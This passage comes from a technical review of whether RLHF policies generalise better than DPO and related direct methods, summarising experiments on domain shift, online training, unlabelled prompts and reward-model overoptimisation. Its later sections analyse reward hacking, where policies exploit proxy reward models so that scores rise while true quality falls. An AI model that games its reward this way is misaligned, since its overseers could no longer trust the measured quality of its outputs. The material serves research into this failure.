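It is unclear what this implies for DPO. RLHF differs from supervised fine-tuning in that it learns from comparisons, uses a reward model, and trains on the policy's own responses. DPO shares the first of these. A DPO policy should also improve on instructions with several steps if the benefit comes from learning which answers people reject, but it may not if the benefit comes from practice on its own mistakes. Best-of-16 used the same reward model as RLHF but did worse on instructions, which suggests that the reward model alone doesn't explain RLHF's advantage. However, best-of-16 can only choose among answers that the fine-tuned model already produces.

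The comparison with imitation may also overstate RLHF's advantage. AlpacaFarm's fine-tuned model learned to imitate answers from an older OpenAI model, text-davinci-003. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) reports that plain supervised fine-tuning on varied prompts, with example answers that include step-by-step reasoning, generalises much better than earlier work suggested. With such data, the gap on Sequential Instructions might have been smaller.

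RLHF produced better but less varied answers. When Kirk and colleagues sampled 16 summaries of the same Reddit post, those from the RLHF policy were much more alike than those from the fine-tuned model. They tried a stronger KL penalty, but this made the summaries worse and even less varied.

### Adapting a policy to the new kind of prompt

The closest recent test is *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026), which compared five ways of training the base models of Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 3 7B on preferences. Two of them, PPO and GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), were reinforcement learning methods with an explicit reward model. GRPO compares each response's score with the average for a group of responses to the same prompt, so it needs no value model. The other three were DPO and two related methods,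 KTO and ORPO. KTO learns from responses labelled individually as desirable or undesirable, and ORPO combines imitation and preference learning in one stage, without a reference policy.

Each method learned from preferences in one domain, and Karouzos and colleagues then tested it in another:

| Task | Labelled prompts | New prompts | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarisation | Reddit posts | CNN and Daily Mail articles | Win rate against a reference summary |
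| Helpful answers | Questions from Reddit's AskEngineers forum | Questions from AskCulinary | Win rate against the answer people preferred |
| Safety | Prompts about cybercrime | Prompts about violence and physical harm | Share of answers that OpenAI's moderation tool does not flag |

GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, judged the first two tasks. On a sample of the forum questions, its judgments matched people's 62% to 80% of the time, while two people agreed with each other 69% to 77% of the time.

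The standard version of the experiment uses only the original domain for supervised fine-tuning and preference training, so it tests (C). Other versions add data from the new domain. In some, the model first learns to imitate responses from the new domain, then trains on preferences from the old one. In another, known as pseudo-labelling, a larger model writes responses to the new prompts, and Karouzos and colleagues label each one as preferred over the dataset's original response.

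They report systematic differences between the preference methods under shift, but they also found that how a model was adapted to the new domain often mattered more than which preference method it used. On news summaries, OLMo trained with DPO on pseudo-labelled pairs had a win rate of 72.3%, higher than any method without pseudo-labels, including PPO and GRPO. Llama did best with supervised fine-tuning on the larger model's summaries and no preference training. Its win rate of 83.4% was the highest in the summarisation test. Without pseudo-labels, performance on news depended mainly on the fine-tuning stage.

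Some of this advantage may come from how it was measured. Pseudo-labelling taught the models to prefer the larger model's summaries to the dataset's reference summaries, and the judge then compared the models' output with reference summaries from the same dataset, so the models had in effect trained for the test. They had also learned from a stronger model, which the models trained without pseudo-labels had not. As in the experiments by Kirk and colleagues, the gain came with less varied output. Pseudo-labelling caused mode collapse, meaning that the model gave nearly the same answer each time.

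A developer who knows which new prompts to expect may therefore gain more from adding examples of them to the training data than from switching between DPO and PPO. Adding examples doesn't help with prompts nobody anticipated, which are the ones (C) is about. There seem to be no published comparisons of RLHF and DPO policies on prompts in a different language from the training prompts, or on conversations much longer than those in training.

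### New responses to familiar kinds of prompt

*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu et al., 2024) is one of the most commonly cited sources for the view that PPO generalises better. In its experiments, PPO beat DPO overall on dialogue, safety and programming. However, the distribution shift it studied was mainly in the responses, and the test prompts came from the same datasets as the training prompts.

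They prove that any policy PPO can reach by fitting a reward model to the labels and optimising it perfectly also minimises the DPO loss, but that PPO cannot reach some of the policies that minimise this loss. They prove the second part with the three-response example described earlier, in which DPO can favour a response that has no label and that the reference policy never produces.

This half of the theorem depends on the reference policy giving the third response a probability of exactly zero. A language model gives every possible response a nonzero probability, so a policy that minimises the DPO loss is also optimal for its own implicit reward. This reward fits the labels as well as any other, so a reward model could have learned it, and PPO could then have reached the same policy.

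For example, suppose the reference policy gives the three responses probabilities of 0.495, 0.495 and 0.01. The labels compare only the first two, so they don't constrain the third score, and a reward model could score the responses 1, 0 and 8. At β = 1, the optimal RLHF policy then gives the third response a probability of 94%. The theorem also guarantees nothing for either method on a prompt that has no labels, because every policy minimises the DPO loss there and every set of scores minimises the reward-model loss.

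The methods still differ in how they apply the KL penalty. PPO measures it on responses that the current policy has just produced, so the penalty applies to any odd text the policy starts to produce. DPO compares its policy with the reference only on the responses in the dataset.

Xu and colleagues illustrated this with a small simulation of eight prompts and eight possible responses. Both DPO and PPO's reward model overrated some responses that the labels didn't cover. DPO raised the probability of one of them from 0.11 to 0.23, whereas PPO kept such responses rare. PPO's advantage in the simulation therefore came from the penalty, not from a more accurate reward.

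The researchers found a similar pattern with Llama 2 7B on SafeRLHF, a dataset with separate labels for helpfulness and safety. The starting model had been trained on Alpaca, so its answers were unlike those in the preference pairs. DPO produced safe answers only 55.4% of the time, compared with 99.5% for PPO. After the researchers fine-tuned the starting model on safe answers from the preference dataset, DPO's rate rose to 71.8%. Removing pairs in which both answers were unsafe raised it to 80.8%. Then removing pairs in which both were safe raised it to 95.8%, but made the answers much less helpful. Iterative DPO, which used a learned reward model to judge answers, reached 99.9%.

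DPO was thus very sensitive to how well the responses in the pairs matched the starting model. This weakness appeared even with the same prompts, and better-matched responses removed most of it without any change to the prompts.

The table gives the main results. The dialogue and safety tests used Llama 2 7B, and the programming tests used Code Llama 34B.

| Dataset | Measure | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Iterative DPO | PPO |
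|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Score from a separate reward model | 0.532 | 0.611 | 0.678 | 0.718 |
| SafeRLHF | Safe answers | 52.1% | 95.8% | 99.9% | 99.5% |
| SafeRLHF | Helpfulness relative to the dataset's official model | −2.12 | −2.86 | −2.96 | +1.69 |
| APPS, introductory problems | Solved within five attempts | 38.6% | not tested | 34.2% | 44.4% |
| APPS, competition problems | Solved within five attempts | 3.9% | not tested | 3.7% | 9.1% |
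| CodeContests | Solved by one of ten programs chosen from 1,000 | 15.2% | 0.0% | 3.2% | 22.4% |

The size of PPO's lead over DPO on dialogue depends on the measure. The separate reward model scored PPO's answers well above DPO's, but when GPT-4 compared each policy's answers with the preferred answers in HH-RLHF, PPO won 57% of the time and DPO 55%.

The differences on programming problems are much larger, but they aren't evidence about learned reward models, because PPO didn't use one there. It received a reward of 10 if a program passed all the test cases and 0 otherwise. Iterative DPO on APPS used the same test cases to label its pairs but still did worse than supervised fine-tuning. On CodeContests, standard DPO trained on correct and incorrect programs from the dataset and produced meaningless code. PPO can evidently have a large advantage without a learned reward model, so a lead for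 PPO on other tasks doesn't prove that reward models generalise.

Xu and colleagues also showed how much PPO's performance depends on its settings. A basic version with a batch size of 64 solved 18.0% of the introductory APPS problems, fewer than half as many as the model it started from. Rescaling the training signal, using larger batches and slowly updating the reference policy raised this to 44.4%. On HH-RLHF, the same changes raised PPO's score only from 0.706 to 0.718, and even the basic version was well ahead of DPO. Poor settings could therefore explain why PPO did worse than DPO on news articles in the original DPO paper, but these results don't show that they did.

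PPO doesn't win every such comparison. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) reports that DPO outperformed PPO when both started from Alpaca-7B. The paper attributes this to PPO's policy producing unfamiliar responses that the reward model scored too highly. This is again a shift in responses, but here it hurt PPO more.

### Fresh responses to the same prompts

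Where RLHF does better, training on fresh responses might itself explain much of the advantage. Offline methods such as DPO train on a fixed set of responses, while online methods such as PPO train on responses from the current policy. To study the effect of this difference, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) kept the loss the same and changed where the responses came from in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*.

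The offline and online versions both used IPO, a relative of DPO that pushes the gap between the two log-ratios towards a fixed target instead of widening it indefinitely. The offline version trained on existing pairs. In the online version, the policy generated two new responses to each prompt and a learned preference model chose the better one. An 11-billion-parameter model, whose judgements were treated as correct, relabelled all the original pairs and later decided which policies were better. The policies and the learned preference model each had 770 million parameters.

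Tang and colleagues compared policies at the same KL divergence from the starting model, since a policy that has moved further has had more chance to improve or get worse. On summaries, helpfulness, harmlessness and Chatbot Arena conversations, the online policies were generally better at a given KL divergence, and their best results were higher. The researchers tried many settings for the offline method but only one for the online method, so if the comparison favoured either method, it was the offline one.

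Tang and colleagues used only prompts from the training data and state that they did not study generalisation to test prompts, so their results are not direct evidence for (C). But they show that an online method with a learned preference model can beat direct training on the same labels even when no prompt is new. A similar lead on unfamiliar prompts could therefore come from the same advantage rather than from better generalisation.

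They then tested several possible explanations. One was that the online method sees more varied responses. They saved every pair from an online run, shuffled the pairs and trained the offline method on them. The offline method now had the same prompts, responses and labels, but it improved little on three of the four datasets. Shuffling did harm only when it was heavy. The policy apparently benefits from getting feedback on a response around the time it would produce that response.

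Response quality didn't explain the gap either. When both responses in every pair came from a policy that had finished online training, offline training improved the starting model only slightly, although the responses were much better than the starting model's own. Pairs that included at least one response from the starting model worked better. Xu and colleagues likewise found that DPO does best when the preference pairs resemble what the model already writes.

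Tang and colleagues also tested whether offline policies write worse responses because they are worse at telling good responses from bad ones. They used each policy's implicit reward to rank the pairs in the preference dataset. The offline policies ranked 60% to 70% of the pairs correctly, while the online policies ranked slightly fewer than half correctly but wrote better responses. Among the offline policies, those that ranked pairs more accurately did not tend to write better responses.

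The result shows that a policy's implicit reward is a bad measure of the quality of its answers. It doesn't mean that a poor reward produces a good policy, because the learned preference model that guided the online policies was more accurate than either kind of policy.

Part of the explanation is that the probability of the winning responses fell during training in every experiment, and it fell most for the offline policies. As with DPO, the winner's margin over the losing response can still grow, but this doesn't help the policy write responses like the winner. An online policy gets feedback on responses it is already likely to give, so each update directly affects what it writes.

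Larger policies reduced the gap but did not close it. Tang and colleagues increased the policy to 11 billion parameters while keeping the same preference model. The offline method caught up slowly when trained on the original pairs, and faster on two of the three datasets in this test when trained on the shuffled pairs from the online run. The researchers did not test the strongest models of the time and leave open whether the gap would eventually disappear.

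## Training on new prompts that have no preference labels

The online policies that Tang and colleagues trained improved without any new prompts. RLHF also lets developers add prompts that have no preference labels. The claim about unlabelled prompts (B) is that the policy can learn something useful from the reward model's scores on them. For example, a developer with 50,000 labelled pairs and a million unlabelled questions from users would fit a reward model to the pairs, then train the policy on a selection of the questions using PPO or a similar method. The reward model's scores are the policy's only feedback on the new questions, so the benefit depends on how good those scores are.

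### How accurate the scores have to be

Errors in the scores do little harm if they affect all responses to a prompt equally. If a reward model scores every answer about tax law three points too high, PPO's value model learns to predict the extra three points, and the update still depends on which answers score higher than others. GRPO removes the error more directly by comparing responses within each group. So the reward model only has to rank the responses to each prompt roughly correctly.

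A reward model can also rank many pairs wrongly and still improve the answers that are kept. Suppose a policy answers 40% of a new kind of question correctly. It writes two answers to each question, and the developer keeps the one the reward model scores higher. Both answers are right 16% of the time, and exactly one is right 48% of the time. If the reward model picks the right answer in 70% of those mixed pairs, 49.6% of the kept answers are correct. Choosing at random would leave the figure at 40%, and a reward model that was right in only 30% of mixed pairs would lower it to 30.4%.

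The gain is much smaller on questions that the policy rarely answers correctly, because there is seldom a correct answer to choose. If the policy gets only 5% right, 9.5% of pairs are mixed, and the same reward model raises accuracy to just 6.9%. Further rounds can build on a small gain, but only while the reward model remains accurate on the policy's new answers.

The reward model's mistakes in this example are random, but real mistakes can follow a pattern. Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF*, describe a pattern that matters especially for new prompts. Training widens the gap between the scores of the chosen and rejected responses, and a network can often do this without using the prompt. For example, if the chosen responses in a dataset are usually longer, a network can fit most of the labels by scoring length. It will then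 give a high score to a three-paragraph reply when a user asks for one word. Mao and colleagues conclude that existing reward models can't reliably evaluate unfamiliar combinations of prompt and response, which fits the weak results that Zhou and Li found when each prompt called for a different style.

A score that ignores the prompt can still help a little. Clear, polite writing is better than muddled, rude writing in reply to most questions, so training a policy with such a score on a million new questions may make all its answers clearer. But the policy would have learned the same thing from the labelled prompts.

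### Choosing prompts that resemble the test

Ivison and colleagues provide the most direct evidence about ordinary preference training. They found that PPO outperformed DPO across varied datasets even without extra prompts, so unlabelled prompts can't explain that lead. They also found that training PPO on prompts more like the test questions improved the policy's performance in maths, but changing the prompts made little or no difference to its overall performance.

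This supports (B) in one subject, mathematics. A plausible reason for the difference is that a general preference dataset contains few mathematics problems but already has plenty of ordinary requests, so adding more of those helps little. The result also depended on knowing what the test would be. A developer who expects mathematics questions can collect some, but that does not prepare the model for kinds of question that nobody expected, which are the subject of the finished-policy claim (C).

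### From easy mathematics to hard mathematics

In a more demanding test, the labels cover only easy problems and the unlabelled prompts are hard ones. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) ran such a test in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* to study how people might supervise AI systems on tasks too difficult for people to judge. They used MATH, a collection of 12,500 competition problems in five levels of difficulty. The easy problems, levels 1 to 3, came with worked solutions and correct answers. For the hard problems, levels 4 and 5, the training data included only the questions.

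The policies were 7- and 34-billion-parameter versions of Llemma, a language model specialised in mathematics. Sun and colleagues first fine-tuned them on solutions to easy problems, then trained process reward models, which score each step of a solution instead of the whole. They used two datasets, PRM800K, in which people had marked each step as right or wrong, and MetaMath, for which an automatic method labelled the steps using the known final answers.

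A step label marks a step as correct, not just as better than an alternative, as a preference label would. The experiment tests whether learned rewards carry over to new prompts, but it may be an easier test than one with human preferences, because the rules of algebra are the same at level 5 as at level 2.

The reward model's scores did carry over to the hard problems. Sun and colleagues had a policy write many solutions to each test problem and compared two ways of choosing an answer. Majority voting takes the most common final answer. Weighted voting adds up the reward model's scores for the solutions that reach each answer and takes the answer with the highest total. With the same number of solutions, weighted voting was more accurate, and its lead was larger on the hard problems. The 34-billion-parameter policy reached 52.5% accuracy on the 500-problem test set with 1,024 solutions per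 problem, although neither it nor the reward model had trained on a worked solution to a hard problem.

They found something similar in programming. A reward model trained only on introductory problems from APPS chose among 16 programs written by Code Llama 34B. The programs it chose solved 10.7% of the interview-level problems, compared with 6.0% when Code Llama wrote a single program, choosing the most probable token each time. On the 100 competition problems, the rate rose from 1% to 3%, a difference of only two problems.

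Choosing among finished answers doesn't change the policy, so to test (B), Sun and colleagues also trained the 7-billion-parameter policy by reinforcement learning and by iterative DPO. The table gives the percentage of test problems solved with one answer per problem. "Easy" and "all" refer to the problems used in this stage of training. On the hard problems, the process reward model was the only source of reward.

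| Labelled data | Method | Problems used | Process reward | Easy test problems | Hard test problems | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRM800K | Supervised fine-tuning only | – | – | 28.2 | 12.2 | 19.8 |
| PRM800K | Iterative DPO | Easy | Yes | 42.0 | 12.2 | 26.4 |
| PRM800K | PPO | Easy | No | 42.0 | 14.1 | 27.4 |
| PRM800K | PPO | All | Yes | 45.4 | 14.9 | 29.4 |
| MetaMath | Supervised fine-tuning only | – | – | 44.1 | 14.9 | 28.8 |
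| MetaMath | Iterative DPO | Easy | Yes | 53.8 | 16.0 | 34.0 |
| MetaMath | Iterative DPO | All | Yes | 49.6 | 10.7 | 29.2 |
| MetaMath | PPO | Easy | No | 50.8 | 15.3 | 32.2 |
| MetaMath | PPO | All | Yes | 53.8 | 16.0 | 34.0 |

PPO did best on both datasets when it trained on all the problems, though iterative DPO on easy problems alone tied with it on MetaMath. Sun and colleagues point out that a score of 34.0% also beats the 33.0% of an earlier model trained with rewards on all five levels. They take the results as evidence that a reward model trained on easy problems can supervise a policy on hard ones.

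These percentages imply that the test set has 238 easy problems and 262 hard ones. When PPO trained on all the problems instead of only the easy ones, the PRM800K policy solved ten more test problems, but eight of them were easy. The MetaMath policy solved nine more, of which seven were easy. Each policy therefore solved two more of the 262 hard problems, a difference that could easily be chance.

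These PPO runs also differ in their rewards. PPO trained on the easy problems alone received a reward only for a correct final answer, while PPO trained on all the problems also received the process reward, including on the easy ones. Since most of the improvement was on easy problems, it may have come mostly from the process reward rather than the extra prompts.

Only the two iterative DPO runs on MetaMath change the prompts while keeping the rewards the same. In these runs, adding the hard problems made the policy worse. It solved 28 hard problems, compared with 42 when trained without them and 39 before this stage of training. It also solved ten fewer easy problems. Perhaps the reward model ranked too many pairs wrongly when a hard problem had no known answer to correct it, or perhaps few of the policy's attempts at hard problems were correct. PPO did not show the same decline with the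 same kind of reward, so the training method may matter too.

I would be wary of leaning on that comparison.

The figures for iterative DPO on easy problems and PPO on all problems are identical in every column. This could be a misprint, although Sun and colleagues also write that both methods did best on this dataset. They report no repeated runs. They also chose when to stop each run by its accuracy on 500 validation problems from all five levels, so correct answers to hard problems slightly influenced training.

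Hard problems may not have been very new to these policies. When Sun and colleagues fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter model on PRM800K solutions from all five levels, it scored 20.6%, compared with 19.8% when they used only easy solutions. On MetaMath, the figures were 31.4% and 30.0%. Imitating easy solutions already generalised almost completely to hard problems, which left little for a reward model to add.

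### From one language to another

The change of prompts is easier to see in *Reuse Your Rewards* (2024), which takes a reward model trained on preferences in a source language and uses it to improve a policy that writes in a target language, such as Spanish. This method needs no preference labels in the target language. The experiments covered summarisation and open-ended dialogue, and used the reward model for both reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling.

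Human judges compared the resulting answers with those of the target-language model before any preference training. The borrowed reward model consistently improved the answers on both tasks. It sometimes did better than a reward model trained in the target language, when judged by both people and language models. The method also helped when there were no target-language examples for supervised fine-tuning.

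This supports (B) more strongly than the mathematics results do, because the improvement appeared with human judges and across two quite different tasks. It also fits Razin and colleagues' finding that explicit reward models handle translated responses better than implicit rewards do, since a multilingual network may represent a Spanish sentence and its English translation similarly.

It is less clear why a reward model trained in another language would ever beat one trained in the target language. The preference data in some languages may be better. A reward model may also learn patterns of wording from its training data that are unrelated to quality, and these may affect its scores less in another language.

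However, the comparison leaves out direct training. A policy trained with DPO on English pairs might also write better Spanish, because the same weights produce both languages. The reward model's transfer therefore doesn't show that a directly trained policy would fail to transfer.

### Direct methods with the same extra prompts

Iterative DPO can use unlabelled prompts too, because a judge supplies the missing preference labels. The judge can be an explicit reward model or a general-purpose language model with written instructions. Using a general-purpose language model avoids the need to fit a reward model to human preferences.

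*Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (Ye, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) used a third kind of judge, a preference model that takes a prompt and two responses and outputs the probability that the first response is better. Unlike a Bradley-Terry reward model, it doesn't score each response separately, so it can represent cyclic preferences, in which A is preferred to B, B to C, and C to A.

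The preference model was also better than the reward model at ranking responses in an area where both had little training data. Ye and colleagues trained the two from the same starting model on the same pairs, few of which involved mathematics or code. On the reasoning section of RewardBench, the preference model based on Gemma-2B ranked 80.7% of pairs correctly and the reward model 74.2%. With Llama 3 8B, the figures were 94.8% and 87.8%. On chat and safety, the two were within two points. An explicit reward model is therefore not necessarily the best at scoring responses to unfamiliar prompts, even among networks trained separately from the policy.

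They then compared offline and online training of a 7-billion-parameter model on prompts from UltraFeedback. A preference model based on Llama 3 8B supplied the true labels in place of people. The offline methods, DPO and IPO, trained on one labelled pair per prompt. In each of three rounds, the online method fitted a new preference model to all the labels so far, trained the policy with IPO on fresh responses, and then collected new labels for the policy's latest responses.

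| Policy | Win rate against offline IPO on UltraFeedback test prompts | Win rate against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 12.1% | 4.63% |
| Offline DPO | 41% | 9.33% |
| Offline IPO | 50% | 9.36% |
| Online IPO | 78% | 17.67% |

Ye and colleagues treat AlpacaEval 2 as a test on unfamiliar prompts. The online policy was trained without PPO and only on prompts from UltraFeedback, yet its win rate on this test was almost twice that of the offline policies.

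The online policy had more labels than the offline methods. Ye and colleagues used a small tournament to find the best of four responses, which takes three comparisons, while the offline methods had one. We therefore can't tell from the experiment how much of the improvement came from fresh responses rather than additional feedback. A developer who has run out of human labels could not repeat this procedure exactly, because the learned preference model would also have to supply the new labels.

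Their argument for fresh responses doesn't depend on this result. On 15,000 prompts, they measured an average KL divergence of 456 between the instruction-tuned 7-billion and 2-billion-parameter Gemma models. This means the smaller model would practically never write the larger one's responses. Labels on those responses therefore provide little information about the smaller model's own responses, even if there are many labels.

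### Turning scores into targets

A developer can also keep the explicit reward model and drop reinforcement learning. Zhang, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *DDO-RM*, have a reward model score a small set of candidate responses to each prompt. They then calculate how the policy should divide its probability among the candidates:

q_i ∝ p_i · exp(η r_i / τ)

Here p_i is the share that the policy currently gives to candidate i, r_i is the candidate's score, and η / τ sets the size of the step. The policy trains to match the shares q_i, which are the exact solution of the RLHF objective for a list of responses short enough that the sum is easy to calculate.

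The targets contain more information than preference labels do. If two candidates have equal shares and the step size is 1, the better one should receive 95.3% of the probability when their scores differ by 3, and 52.5% when they differ by 0.1. A preference label would be the same in both cases. The reward model can estimate the size of the difference, including for prompts without labels, because it has learned from many other pairs.

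Zhang and colleagues have so far tested the method only on labelled pairs from UltraFeedback. With Pythia 410M, a very small model, the trained policy ranked 56.0% of held-out pairs correctly, compared with 52.4% for DPO. Both figures are close to the 50% that guessing would give. Tang and colleagues also found that ranking accuracy is a poor guide to the quality of a policy's answers. Zhang and colleagues call their results preliminary and say that PPO with the same reward model would be the fairer comparison.

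### A policy that labels its own responses

The judge that takes the least extra work to obtain is the DPO policy's own implicit reward. The policy is already optimal for this reward, so in theory it has nothing to learn from it, provided that the labels match the win probabilities the reward implies. For example, if the implicit rewards for two responses differ by 1, the higher-reward response should win 73.1% of comparisons, and labels that favoured it 73.1% of the time would leave the policy unchanged.

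Developers usually mark the response with the higher score as the winner. The label then favours that response 100% of the time, and the loss on the pair falls from 0.313 to 0.049 if the gap between the two scores grows from 1 to 3. Training therefore makes the policy more confident in the rankings it already had. If it ranks 70% of pairs on the new prompts correctly, it also becomes more confident in its wrong rankings of the other 30%.

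Self-labelling may still improve the policy's answers if the correct rankings outweigh the incorrect ones. In the iterative DPO test by Lin and colleagues, it helped only about a quarter as much as labels from an explicit reward model. Both versions used the same new prompts, so the prompts alone can't explain the larger gain with the reward model.

### Separating the reward model, the prompts and the responses

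An experiment can show whether a benefit comes from the separate scorer, the extra prompts or the fresh responses only if it changes one and holds the other two constant. The table lists the comparisons that come closest to doing this.

| Comparison | What changes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues, iterative DPO with two scorers | Scorer | The explicit reward model helps more |
| Li and colleagues, simulated RLHF with neural networks | Prompts | Extra prompts help |
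| Ivison and colleagues, PPO with different prompts | Prompts | Matching prompts help in mathematics, with little or no effect overall |
| Sun and colleagues, iterative DPO on MetaMath | Prompts | Extra hard problems do harm |
| Sun and colleagues, PPO | Prompts and reward | A small gain, mostly on easy problems |
| Tang and colleagues, online IPO and IPO on the same pairs shuffled | When the policy sees each response | Online training is better on most datasets |
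| Ye and colleagues, online and offline IPO | Responses and number of labels | Online training is much better |

Training on fresh responses helps most consistently, and it helps direct methods as well as PPO. The results of adding extra prompts range from a clear benefit to a clear loss. The evidence for an advantage from an explicit reward model comes mainly from one small model, and that reward model was already more accurate on familiar pairs.

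No published study, including those from 2025 and 2026, seems to vary both the scorer and the prompts in a way that would settle the question. Such a study could fit an explicit reward model and a DPO policy to the same labelled pairs, then use the reward model and the DPO policy's implicit reward to train new policies with the same online method. For each reward, one policy would train only on the labelled prompts and another on a mixture of labelled and unlabelled prompts, for the same number of steps. The study would then test all four policies on held-out prompts of the same kind as the unlabelled ones.

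Suppose training on the extra prompts raised the win rate by six points with the explicit reward and by five with the implicit one. Nearly all of the benefit would then come from training on new prompts, and developers using direct methods could get it too. If the implicit reward gave a gain of only one point, most of the benefit would come from using the explicit reward model.

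## What happens when a policy is optimised against a reward model

Training on unlabelled prompts helps only while the reward model scores responses accurately, which becomes harder as training continues. The policy's responses become less like those the reward model was trained on, and each update favours responses with high scores, including those scored too highly. This is the main objection to the idea that RLHF generalises better.

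Suppose one response in 1,000 is bad but gets a higher score from the reward model than any good answer. This barely affects the model's accuracy on random pairs. In best-of-10 sampling, about 1% of users get a bad answer. In best-of-1,000 sampling, 63% do, because that is how often the candidates include at least one overrated response. PPO has a similar effect, because it raises the probability of an overrated response whenever the policy produces one.

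If a policy is optimised against a reward model for long enough, its score under the reward model keeps rising while the true quality of its answers falls. This is known as overoptimisation.

### The overoptimisation curve

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how this happens. Tracking true quality with human judges would have taken too many labels, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model from OpenAI's InstructGPT project instead. They treated this "gold" model's scores as the truth and used it to label pairs of responses. They then trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those pairs. They optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, using best-of-n sampling or PPO, and recorded the gold scores of its answers.

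The gold score rose at first, reached a peak and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the starting one, these formulas fit the results:

gold score = d(α − βd) for best-of-n

gold score = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning

α and β are fitted to each experiment, and this β is unrelated to the one that sets the KL penalty. A larger α makes the score rise faster at first, and a larger β makes the gain wear off sooner. Gold scores are measured in standard deviations, with the starting policy's average set to 0.

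For best-of-n, the KL divergence depends only on n and equals log n − (n − 1)/n. With 1,000 candidates it is 6.908 − 0.999 = 5.909, so d is 2.431. Taking α = 1 and β = 0.25 as illustrative values, the gold score is 2.431 × (1 − 0.25 × 2.431) = 0.95. The same calculation for other values of n gives:

| Candidates (n) | KL divergence | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
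| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

Most of the benefit comes from the first few candidates, and at the largest sample size the gain is a third below its peak. In general, the peak is at d = α/(2β) with a height of α²/(4β), so halving β doubles both.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results for up to 1,000 candidates, then tested it with 60,000. The new results matched the formula, which is better evidence for it than a close fit to the data used to choose it.

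One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With ten candidates, the proxy scored "A sponge" highest. With 100, its top answer was a sentence about a tornado, which the proxy scored at 0.90 and the gold model at −0.34. With 30,000, its top answer was a description of a pothole, which the gold model scored at 0.55, slightly above the sponge's 0.48. The gold model is evidently wrong sometimes too. The curves therefore show how far the two models' scores diverge, and people might judge the answers differently.

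Random noise in the proxy can't by itself explain why the gold score falls. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise of the same variance, and both are normally distributed. A response whose proxy score is 2 above average then has a gold score that is, on average, 1 above average, so picking responses with higher proxy scores still raises the gold score on average. For the gold score to fall, the proxy's errors must get worse as the responses become less familiar. For example, a proxy trained on answers of moderate length may learn to reward length and keep rewarding it after extra length stops being useful.

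Gao and colleagues drew all their prompts from one broad collection of instructions. The overoptimisation they observed therefore came from a shift in the policy's responses rather than in the kind of prompt.

### Larger reward models and more labelled prompts

Overoptimisation was less severe with larger proxies. In the reinforcement learning experiments, α was nearly the same for every proxy size, but β fell steadily as the proxies grew, so the peak came later and was higher.

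More labels helped as well, once there were enough of them. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Going over the same comparisons again made almost no difference. A single pass over 2,000 comparisons gave a loss of 0.686 on held-out pairs, and four passes gave 0.684, while a single pass over 8,000 different comparisons gave 0.655. (A model that scored every response equally would have a loss of 0.693.)

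A larger policy did not make overoptimisation worse. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from optimisation than a 1.2-billion-parameter one because it started out better, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Gao and colleagues tried only these two sizes, both far smaller than current models.

They found no clean formula for the effect of the amount of data. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proposes one. Its experiment is more relevant to new prompts because the researchers added data by adding prompts. They increased the number of labelled prompts from 2 to 1,000, with 300 comparisons per prompt, so the total rose from 600 to 300,000. A 70-billion-parameter reward model provided the labels, and the proxies had 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The researchers then used each proxy to choose among up to 8,192 responses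 to each of 128 prompts absent from its training data.

The highest gold score each proxy could reach on these prompts grew roughly in line with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. If the gain were exactly proportional to √(log M), 500 times as many comparisons would raise it by only 40%. A formula using log M instead of √(log M) fitted the smallest proxy about equally well, but straight-line growth fitted every proxy badly. The pattern also held when the researchers added noise that changed a third of the labels.

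Their theory puts an upper limit on the gain:

gain ≤ σ √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where σ is the spread of true rewards, K is the allowed KL divergence, and p is the share of all possible responses that would be suitable for a given prompt. Once K exceeds log(1 + 2pM), further optimisation can't raise this limit. With 300,000 comparisons and p = 0.01, that happens at a KL divergence of 8.7. If p is only 0.001, it happens at 6.4. Aouad and colleagues describe p as a stylised measure of how well labels carry over from one prompt to another, so on this account the less the labels carry over, the less optimisation they can support.

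In the theory, however, the label on one response gives no information about responses outside the labelled set. A real reward model can learn about a response from labels on similar ones, so p leaves out most of what people mean by generalisation. The experiment doesn't have this problem, but it doesn't test prompt shift, because its test prompts came from the same collection of user conversations as the labelled ones, and about a third of each set concerned coding. It shows that a reward model can improve answers to unlabelled prompts if they are similar to the labelled ones. The researchers also didn't train any policies, and only selected or reweighted responses from an existing model.

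### Direct training degrades too

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that DPO also has this problem, even though it never uses a reward model to score unfamiliar responses. They trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO, IPO and a third direct method, SLiC, which stops widening the gap between two responses once it is large enough. They ran each method with seven strengths of KL penalty. GPT-4 then compared the models' summaries of 256 held-out posts with the summaries in the dataset.

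As the policies moved away from the reference policy, their win rates rose and then fell, much like the gold scores of RLHF policies. With a weak penalty, many runs peaked after a quarter of one pass through the data and then got worse. The 1-billion-parameter model moved furthest from the reference policy and began to decline almost immediately. The 6.9-billion-parameter model declined less, and with IPO it declined little or not at all. DPO and SLiC followed the same general pattern with Gemma 2 2B on Anthropic's dialogue data.

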